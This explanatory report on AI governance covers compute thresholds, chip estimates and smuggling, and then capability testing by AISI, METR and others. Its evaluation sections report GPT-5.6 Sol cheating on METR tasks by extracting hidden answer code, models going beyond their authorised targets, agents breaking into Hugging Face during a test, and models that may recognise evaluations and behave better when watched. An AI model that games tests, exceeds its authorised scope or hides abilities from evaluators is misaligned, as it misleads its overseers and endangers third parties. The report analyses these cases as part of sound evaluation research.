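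## Estimating compute from outside and setting thresholds by it

The Commerce Department's June order named the two models it covered, but a law that applies to every developer has to describe its targets in general terms. Legislators have mostly used training compute to do this. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP until President Trump revoked it, and California's SB 53 also uses 10²⁶. Developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders usually have to estimate it to tell whether a model exceeds a threshold.

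### Two ways to estimate a training run

One method estimates training compute from the model's design. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, as the model processes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A dense language model uses every parameter to process every token. For each token, this takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the EU's threshold.

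Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula should count only the active parameters, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all of them gives 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly puts the model above the EU's threshold. An analyst who knows a model's size but not its design can easily misjudge whether it exceeds the legal threshold.

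The other method starts from the hardware and multiplies chips × peak speed × utilisation × time. Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) on 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 35% utilisation:

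20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An outsider would rarely know these inputs exactly. With 10,000 to 30,000 chips and utilisation of 25% to 45%, the total could range from 1.9 × 10²⁵ to 1.05 × 10²⁶. Even the lowest figure is nearly double the EU's threshold, so this rough estimate is enough to show that the AI Act's presumption applies.

By the same estimate, the model probably didn't pass 10²⁶, because only the most extreme combinations exceed it (fewer than one in 200, if all are equally likely). But this isn't conclusive, because the calculation treats the chips' peak speed as known. Chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on more precise 16-bit ones, and developers usually don't disclose which they used. If this company used 8-bit numbers and kept the same utilisation, the central estimate would double to 1.1 × 10²⁶, just over the threshold.

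When a developer publishes enough detail, outsiders can check the two methods against each other. DeepSeek reported about 2.7 million chip-hours for the main training run of DeepSeek-V3, on chips with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At full speed, the chips would have performed about 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. The design-based estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ therefore implies a utilisation of about a third, which is ordinary. For most leading closed models, outsiders have neither the parameter count nor the chip-hours.

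In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the fullest defence of such thresholds, Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard way to measure training compute. They think how it is measured hardly matters when the compute used to train the largest models grows about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for following the industry's trend, but the choice of method could decide the legal status of a model close to the threshold.

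### Counting chips from announcements and satellite images

The hardware method requires a chip count, which several groups have tried to supply. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled a dataset of about 500 AI clusters that started up between 2019 and early 2025. They searched company announcements, records of notable AI models and the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that relies on voluntary submissions. They included clusters with at least 1% of the performance of the most powerful one at the time. Where an owner gave only a vague number, such as "more than 4,000" chips, they estimated the count and recorded their reasoning.

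Pilz and colleagues estimated that the dataset covers 10–20% of the world's AI cluster capacity by comparing the chips in it with estimates of total chip production. Coverage varies by chip and company. The dataset includes 20–37% of all Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of Google's own chips, and about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for China. It covers 43% of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. It has a matching cluster for about half of the largest known training runs, and the match is officially confirmed for a third.

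This dataset is fairly good evidence about the top of the market, because companies like to advertise their largest clusters. It shows the performance of the leading clusters doubling every nine months. It is weaker evidence about who owns the clusters. Pilz and colleagues attribute about 75% of the capacity in the dataset to the United States and 15% to China, a split they believe is broadly representative. A separate check on China's total supports this, since it found the same 10–20% coverage. But some Chinese owners want to hide their chips from US regulators, and a company's absence from the list is not evidence that it has no large cluster.

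Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, tries to reduce the dependence on announcements by looking for the data centers themselves. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described a database that started with 13 large US sites, or about 15% of the world's AI compute. By September 2026 the database had grown to 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In November the estimate was 45%, and Epoch AI gave a 90% chance that the true figure was between 30% and 78%.

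Epoch AI's *Methodology* for this database explains how to estimate the number of chips in a data centre from satellite images. AI chips produce so much heat that most large data centres have cooling equipment on the roof or around the building. Analysts count the cooling units and fans, measure the fans, and use specifications for hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. From this they estimate how much power the computers draw. They then infer which chips the owner was probably buying at the time and divide the power by the amount each chip needs, including its share of the server around it. They check their estimates against building permits and company statements.

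The method can be very accurate. From seven cooling towers at a Google data centre in Omaha, the model estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what a permit document implied. Epoch AI reckons 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But Epoch tuned the model partly on the cases it uses to measure its errors, so performance on new sites could be worse. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for a single building. Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious fans outside, so the model doesn't work on them.

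Other outside data come from sales. In a separate *Methodology* for chip sales, Epoch AI divides Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI hardware by estimated prices to get the number of chips sold. It can compare the result with Nvidia's own statement that it had shipped four million chips of its Hopper generation and three million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025. Few companies give outsiders such a check. Mistakes can also sit in the totals for a while. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 it removed about a million H100-equivalents, roughly 5% of its total, because it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. (An H100-equivalent is the computing performance of one Nvidia H100 chip.)

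A regulator could buy more detailed data. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions that the research firm SemiAnalysis also models data centres from satellite images but sells the results privately. Private data is harder to use in rulemaking because companies and courts can't examine how the seller produced it.

Even a perfect map of data centres would supply only the number of chips and their peak speed for the hardware formula, not how long a company trained a given model or at what utilisation. It often wouldn't show which company was using the chips either, because AI developers rent much of their compute under secret agreements. But such data can set an upper limit on the compute a company could have used. A company with access to 1,000 of the chips in the example above could not reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days even at full speed. By contrast, xAI's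 Colossus had a peak speed of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second in March 2025, and at 35% utilisation it would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about 17 days. A regulator could therefore use outside data to decide which companies to ask, but would still need them to report how much compute they used.

### Estimating how many chips smugglers have moved

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. How well the restrictions work depends partly on how many chips still get through, and people who know the number have good reasons not to disclose it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

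The figure combines an estimate of the chips leaving legitimate supply chains with an estimate of the chips on sale inside China. For the first, Epoch AI counted about 280,000 H100-equivalents in allegations from indictments and news investigations. Half of that comes from a single case, in which US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Epoch AI then lowered the total to allow for false allegations and shipments that never arrived, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The result was 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

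Epoch AI estimated the market inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. It assumed between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The estimate of diverted chips depends most on the detection rate, for which there is little evidence. Epoch AI took 25% as its central value, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The known 280,000 chips would imply 2.8 million in all if investigators detect 10% of chip smuggling, and 350,000 if they detect 80%. The combined interval is also probably too narrow. Epoch AI averages random draws from its two estimates, which shrinks the range. That is justified only to the extent that their errors are independent, and several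 of the same cases appear in both estimates.

Earlier estimates broadly agree with Epoch AI's. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000. It simulated smuggling by shell companies that buy small batches from resellers and by working cloud companies, set up as fronts, that buy chips in bulk and re-export some of them. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, projected from that work to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI also adapted its resale estimate from the CNAS model, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent studies.

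Customs records are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers have a strong reason to misdescribe shipments leaving Malaysia but less reason to do so on arrival, since selling the chips is legal in China. If the whole $3.2 billion gap was smuggled servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, around 180,000 H100-equivalents would have entered China by this route alone. But two countries' trade figures often differ for reasons other than smuggling, such as goods passing through a third port.

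All this is good evidence that smuggling is substantial, and it would support spending more on enforcement, but it does not establish how much the controls reduce China's compute. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, smuggling was a secondary source of chips, while at the high end it brought in more than legal imports and domestic production combined. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total anywhere between 1.8 million and 4.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. This uncertainty carries over to any model of how long the controls delay Chinese developers.

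### What a threshold stands in for

Ideally, a law would set the duties for each model by how much harm the model is likely to cause, but nobody can measure that yet. Heim and Koessler point out that estimates of risk from such a new and general technology have to rely on modeling and expert judgment, because there is little history, and that they can miss important scenarios. A legislature therefore chooses something it can measure and hopes it correlates with risk.

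*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts the candidates into four kinds:

| Threshold based on | Possible measure for AI | Example from another field | When the number is known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Employees or revenue | US employers with ten or fewer workers are partly exempt from keeping injury logs | Before training | Small firms can build powerful models |
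| Cost | Training compute or money spent on it | US air pollution permits for plants that emit over 100 or 250 tons a year | Roughly, before training | Only loosely related to risk |
| Model | Score on a test of hacking ability | A limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | After training | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| Impact | Number of users | Extra EU duties for online platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release | Harm may come before the number is known |

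The best threshold depends on the purpose of the rule, and the California Report recommends starting from that purpose. A revenue threshold makes sense for sparing start-ups paperwork, but it is a poor way to find dangerous models, because a small company can produce a hugely influential model, as the report says DeepSeek did. A threshold based on a number known only after release cannot trigger duties during training, such as protecting a half-finished model from theft.

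Legislators can also combine measures. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have used a training cost of $100 million alongside compute. SB 53 applies some duties to every developer of a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and reserves the heaviest for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The revenue threshold protects small companies, and revenue is easy to report. But a well-funded laboratory with a very capable model and almost no sales would escape the heaviest duties.

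It also matters who can check a developer's reported compute. A New York City law on automated hiring tools let employers decide whether it covered them, and research cited in the California Report found widespread "null compliance", with hardly any employers publishing the required audits. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is easier to check than most alternatives, because cloud companies that rent out chips can see how much a customer uses without seeing the model. Such checks are still mostly a possibility. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examined the EU and US rules and found that none had an independent technical way to verify reported compute. Cloud companies also can't provide an outside check on developers that own their data centres, such as Google and xAI.

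### Where 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ came from

No one has observed harm beginning at either threshold. The main empirical support for using compute at all comes from scaling laws, which researchers found by training models of different sizes and measuring the results. As training compute rises, a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way, and models with lower prediction errors tend to do better on practical tasks. This suggests that more compute generally means a more capable model, but it does not show how much compute is dangerous.

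Each threshold was set relative to existing models. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler placed the frontier between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. By July, one developer had officially reported passing 10²⁵ with a model available in the EU, and outside estimates put a few other models above that level, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. No developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁶.

The EU's threshold therefore covered the best models of the time, which fits the AI Act's definition of "high impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The argument for covering existing models was that they might already show early signs of dangerous abilities, and that governments should not have to rely on developers' assurances that they did not. The US threshold covered only models that nobody had yet built, on the theory that the next generation was the most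 likely to pose unexpected dangers. Both are reasonable judgments about which models to examine, but neither was based on data about harms.

Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million at 10²⁶, on rather optimistic assumptions about chip rental prices. Because of this cost, thresholds this high leave out academics and most start-ups. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly argues for a threshold of 10²⁶ because only a few companies can manage such training runs, and only once or twice a year.

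The executive order also set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data, but there was less evidence to support it. Heim and Koessler found little research on whether scaling laws hold for such models. Specialised biological tools also need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover many more developers.

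Proposals for international agreements set very different compute limits, which shows how little the evidence determines the right one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight proposals, four of which specified how much training compute to prohibit. Their limits ranged from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. The lowest matches the limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which was set slightly below the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 because models of that size appeared safe with the algorithms of mid-2025. That experience supports the claim that models below the limit are safe, but it does not show that models above it are dangerous. Between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the limit by mid-2025. The proposal itself describes a limit based on what a model can do as preferable.

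### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute is related to prediction error, prediction error to capability, and capability to risk, and each link is imperfect. The link between capability and risk is especially loose, because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute only as an initial filter. A model that exceeds the threshold would get a closer look, and the results of tests and risk assessments would then determine which safeguards it needs.

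Compute has several practical advantages for that limited job. A developer can estimate it before training starts, because it has to budget for the chips, and the calculation takes little work. Compute is also hard to game, because with a given algorithm, cutting it makes the model worse, whereas a developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping the underlying ability. And because compute costs money, companies that reach the threshold can afford to comply.

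When crossing the threshold leads only to further scrutiny, missing a dangerous model is worse than catching a harmless one. The developer of a harmless model has to pay for some tests and paperwork, but the regulator may not learn of a dangerous model it missed until something goes wrong. That favours a fairly low threshold. If crossing the threshold meant a ban, catching a harmless model would do far more damage, and Heim and Koessler argue that stricter requirements should come with higher thresholds.

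The AI Act largely follows this design. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and the extra duties apply unless the developer rebuts that presumption. For a smaller model, the burden of proof is on the Commission, which has to show systemic risk using criteria such as the number of users.

### Better algorithms, reasoning and GPT-5

The most serious problem for a fixed threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute. If the compute needed halved every year, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2026 and fall well below the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-V3 suggests that this problem is real. It used less than a third of the compute at which the EU's presumption begins, yet the *International Agreement* proposal describes it as still near the state of the art in August 2025.

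Heim and Koessler reply that these improvements come gradually and are not a way of evading the rules. A developer with a better algorithm can usually combine it with more compute to build a still stronger model, so the most capable models should tend to stay above the threshold. This is a good answer if the purpose is to monitor the frontier, where new abilities first appear, but a worse one if the purpose is to control a specific ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, because that ability remains just as dangerous once a model trained with little compute has it.

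Reasoning raises a different problem because a model that works longer on each question uses more compute when it runs. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws built around pretraining, the large initial training run, could lose their effectiveness just as new kinds of risk appeared. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the compute thresholds it reviewed attached any duty to run-time compute. It suggests that repeated sampling and longer reasoning might let a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP match one trained with 10²⁶.

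A hundredfold saving would be well above the gains reported in research that Heim and Koessler cite, which found that improvements made after pretraining were equivalent to using 5 to 20 times more training compute. Heim and Koessler expected such methods to make all models more capable without lifting small models above much larger ones, partly because some of the methods work better on larger models. Still, a 20-fold gain is larger than the gap between the EU and US thresholds.

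Their recommendation to count only pretraining compute has become harder to justify. They made it because later stages usually added about 1%, and at most about 14%, for general-purpose models. Reasoning models use much more compute in a second stage of training, in which they attempt problems and successful answers are reinforced. The AI Act's recitals include such later stages in the total, along with compute used to generate synthetic training data, and SB 53 also counts later training. Including this compute makes the total a better guide to capability but harder to calculate, particularly when a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The total still excludes the compute that users consume after release.

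GPT-5 is a striking example of this shift. In September 2025, analysts at Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, a generally less capable model released about five months earlier. They thought OpenAI had focused on the later stages of training on a smaller model. OpenAI has published neither figure, so this remains an outside estimate with the weaknesses described above. If it is right, a compute threshold set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, despite GPT-5 being more capable.

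The example is weaker evidence against a low threshold, because both models were probably well above 10²⁵. A filter only has to separate models that deserve attention from the thousands that do not, without ranking the ones it catches. The same analysts thought the drop would be temporary and that GPT-6 would probably use more compute again. Outsiders still can't check this for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months, but that capacity is used both to train models and to run them for users, so the figure doesn't show how much went into training GPT-6 Astra.

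These objections are stronger against a compute cap than against a reporting duty, because a cap depends on compute closely tracking danger, while a model that a reporting threshold misses can still be brought under the duty by another route. The California Report therefore concludes that training compute should not be used alone and is best suited to cheap initial screening.

### Updating the thresholds

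A fixed compute threshold goes out of date, and there can be reasons both to lower it and to raise it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because smaller training runs can then produce models with dangerous abilities. But the same progress, along with cheaper chips, brings more developers above any given threshold. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of computing power per dollar about every two years, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost about half that in 2026. Keeping a low threshold would then put duties meant for large companies on start-ups and universities. Another reason to raise the threshold is that experience may show that models above it are harmless, or that society has learned to cope with them.

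Laws that set a compute threshold usually let a regulator change it. The AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold to reflect developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler think the reference to hardware efficiency may rest on a misunderstanding. More efficient hardware makes training cheaper, which affects how many companies the rule covers, but it doesn't make a model trained with a given amount of compute more dangerous. They also criticise the Act for leaving out better knowledge about which models are risky, which they consider the main reason to change the threshold. SB 53 leaves the decision to the legislature but has a state agency recommend changes to its definitions every year from 2027.

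A law could instead set a threshold that moves by itself, for example at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model. The threshold would stay near the frontier without a new decision each year. But if the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year, a model at the frontier would fall below the threshold after about 20 months. That may be acceptable for a rule about unfamiliar abilities, which people should understand better by then, but it makes little sense for abilities that stay dangerous. The largest developer could also free its rivals from the rule by training a bigger model. And the regulator would need to know the compute of the largest model, which outsiders currently can't measure.

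Changing the threshold will not help if compute stops being a useful guide, so the California Report recommends that lawmakers also provide a way to replace the metric. The AI Act partly does this by letting the Commission classify a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its performance on tests or a reach of at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model that the threshold has missed. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, an alert may be quicker than lowering the threshold, which would also bring in dozens of models that nobody is worried about.

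## Model tests and randomised trials

Training compute can at best identify the models that deserve a closer look. That usually means a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, such as breaking into a computer network or troubleshooting a biology experiment. Developers, government institutes and private research groups run these tests. For an unreleased model, the results are often the only direct evidence of how dangerous it is.

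A high score does not justify a rule by itself. Suppose a model breaks into a simulated company network, and a regulator wants to forbid its release until the developer adds safeguards. The regulator has to argue that:

- the model can carry out the attack in a test;
- a malicious user could carry it out with the model;
- such attacks would cause harm in the real world;
- the rule would prevent that harm.

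A regulator who is 80% sure of each statement, assuming the ones above it are true, should be only about 41% sure that all four are true (0.8⁴). Capability tests support the statement about the model, and trials with human participants support the statement about the user. Neither provides much evidence about harm, which also depends on how many people want to attack and how well their targets can defend themselves. The statement about the rule is an effect claim, and a model's score provides little evidence for or against it.

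### A simulated attack in ten runs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts.

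Successes doubled in a month, from 3 in 10 attempts to 6 in 10, but ten attempts are too few to show that the true success rate doubled. If the attempts are independent, the exact 95% interval for the true rate is 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. Two equally good versions with a true rate near 50% would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version probably was better, since it also completed a second simulated network that the earlier one had failed to complete. A hundred attempts would have given a much clearer answer, since the interval for 30 successes in 100 is 21% to 40%.

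This imprecision matters less for showing that a model can complete the attack, because one success is enough if the test is sound. A low success rate isn't very reassuring, because an attacker can often try again. At a true rate of 7%, twenty independent attempts would produce at least one success about three times in four, unless a failed attempt alerted the target. Showing that a model is safe is much harder, because a model that failed all ten attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 31%.

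AISI also records how far each attempt gets. The April version completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, but the steps are not equally hard. The later ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to a TechInformed article on Kimi K3, a Chinese model that has since completed the attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes scoring by nine milestones instead of 32 steps, which could give the same attempt a different score.

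### One model, several scores

When METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it got three very different results from one set of runs. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task that the model completes half the time. It counts length in the hours a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon depended on what METR did with the cheating attempts:

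| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures robust. The standard method may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success may overstate it, because copying an answer doesn't show that the model could have worked it out. The cheating is still relevant to a regulator worried about hacking, because finding weak points in a test environment is a related skill.

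METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but a regulator who cited it would be relying largely on the developer's own results and an extrapolation.

Scores can vary just as much without any cheating. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. A model plays them through a harness, the software that connects it to the test and controls what it can remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% in a harness that uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's private reasoning between moves and to summarise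 long histories. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in that second harness, more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort.

Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies' models, while OpenAI's features show how well Astra does when it runs as its developer intended. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage did this when it set Astra's 99.9% against the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

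OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the model could keep its reasoning and summarise its history. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings that its products use. That advice is sensible, but OpenAI wanted a high score on this benchmark. If a high score on a hacking test triggered a legal duty, a developer would have a reason to prefer a harness that discards the model's earlier reasoning, since that could lower the score.

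A law that imposed extra safeguards on any model scoring above 80% would therefore have to specify the harness, the number of attempts and the computing budget for each attempt. AISI limits each of its shorter hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers should instead use the best tools and the largest budget that a plausible attacker would have.

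### When the model outgrows the test

To put an upper limit on a model's ability, testers need tasks that the model fails. If it passes nearly everything, the result shows only that the model is at least that capable. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours partly because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks. A law that applied to models with a time horizon above 40 hours could not be enforced against that model on such evidence.

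AISI had the same trouble with its shorter hacking tasks. Only six of them take a human expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time despite the token limit. Human experts have done only a few timed runs of those six, so how long the tasks take people is also uncertain.

AISI then spent five months building a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12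 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Even 12 successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%, but the sample size is a minor problem here because the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck. The test cannot show how much harder a network the two newer models could have broken into, or which of them is more capable. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, against $429 for its predecessor.

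At that price, a hundred runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost roughly $17,000, which a government can easily afford. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) quotes the law scholar Kevin Frazier's warning that only people with access to computing power can do the research needed to hold developers accountable. That is a serious problem for universities and small nonprofits. AISI is probably limited more by expert time than by computing power, because a test takes months of expert work and may be too easy by the time it is ready.

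Some tests are still hard enough to measure further progress. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, reports that the model solved none of the "Elite" challenges, which involve finding new vulnerabilities in real software and hardware. But it solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and only 30% of the "Medium" ones, so the labels do not match how difficult the challenges are for a model. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a model that fails at one level will also fail at higher ones.

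### Faulty tests and models that recognise them

Large tests usually contain some faulty items, such as a wrong answer in the key or an automatic checker that rejects a correct solution. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect model would score 95%, and a model that scored much higher would probably have had access to the key. Such errors hardly matter when models score 30%, but they can account for most of the remaining failures when scores are close to the maximum. Leaked questions instead inflate scores, because a model trained on the answers can score well without having the skill.

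A fault in a test can also change what the result proves without making it worthless. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router in Zero Energy let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the machines on the network's edge. The result is still good evidence of what the models can do once they have a foothold in a network, but much weaker evidence that they could get in from outside. AISI disclosed the mistake and plans to test both starting positions separately.

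A model that recognises a test is harder to assess, because it may behave better than it would in real use or hide an ability. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. It also saw the model cheat openly and found this somewhat reassuring, because a developer that catches and reports such behaviour would probably also notice worse behaviour. METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

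Some good results are difficult to interpret because the model may have recognised the test. After its agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have learned what this kind of test looks like. Testers can't tell which from the score alone. They can look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, if the developer gives them access, and compare its conduct in tests with records of its conduct in ordinary use.

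### What novices did with AI in a laboratory

In a hacking test the model does nearly all the work, so a malicious user may need to add little more than an instruction. In biology, somebody still has to handle the cells and equipment, so researchers run uplift trials, which measure how much better people do a task with AI than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift trial in a laboratory.

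The trial included 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

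The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, meaning chance alone could easily have produced it.

The trial doesn't establish that AI did not help. The ratio of the completion rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people finished that the trial could have missed quite large effects. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising completion from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial like this would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the improvement.

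Before the results were known, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it, a ratio of 2.25. They clearly overestimated how many novices would finish, but their ratio is within the trial's interval. The trial is still evidence against very large effects. About 95% of the novices with access to mid-2025 models failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, even though the researchers had supplied the laboratory and materials.

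Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect was positive. (The two intervals have the same upper limit by coincidence.) They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. But other results point the same way. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The most likely interpretation is a modest benefit of uncertain size.

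In a legal dispute, whichever side had the burden of proof would lose on this evidence, because it neither shows that mid-2025 models substantially help novices nor rules out a doubling.

#### Why the result ages

The models used in the trial are already out of date. Participants got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end, and the paper appeared six months after the laboratory work finished. By December 2026, developers had released several more generations of models. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

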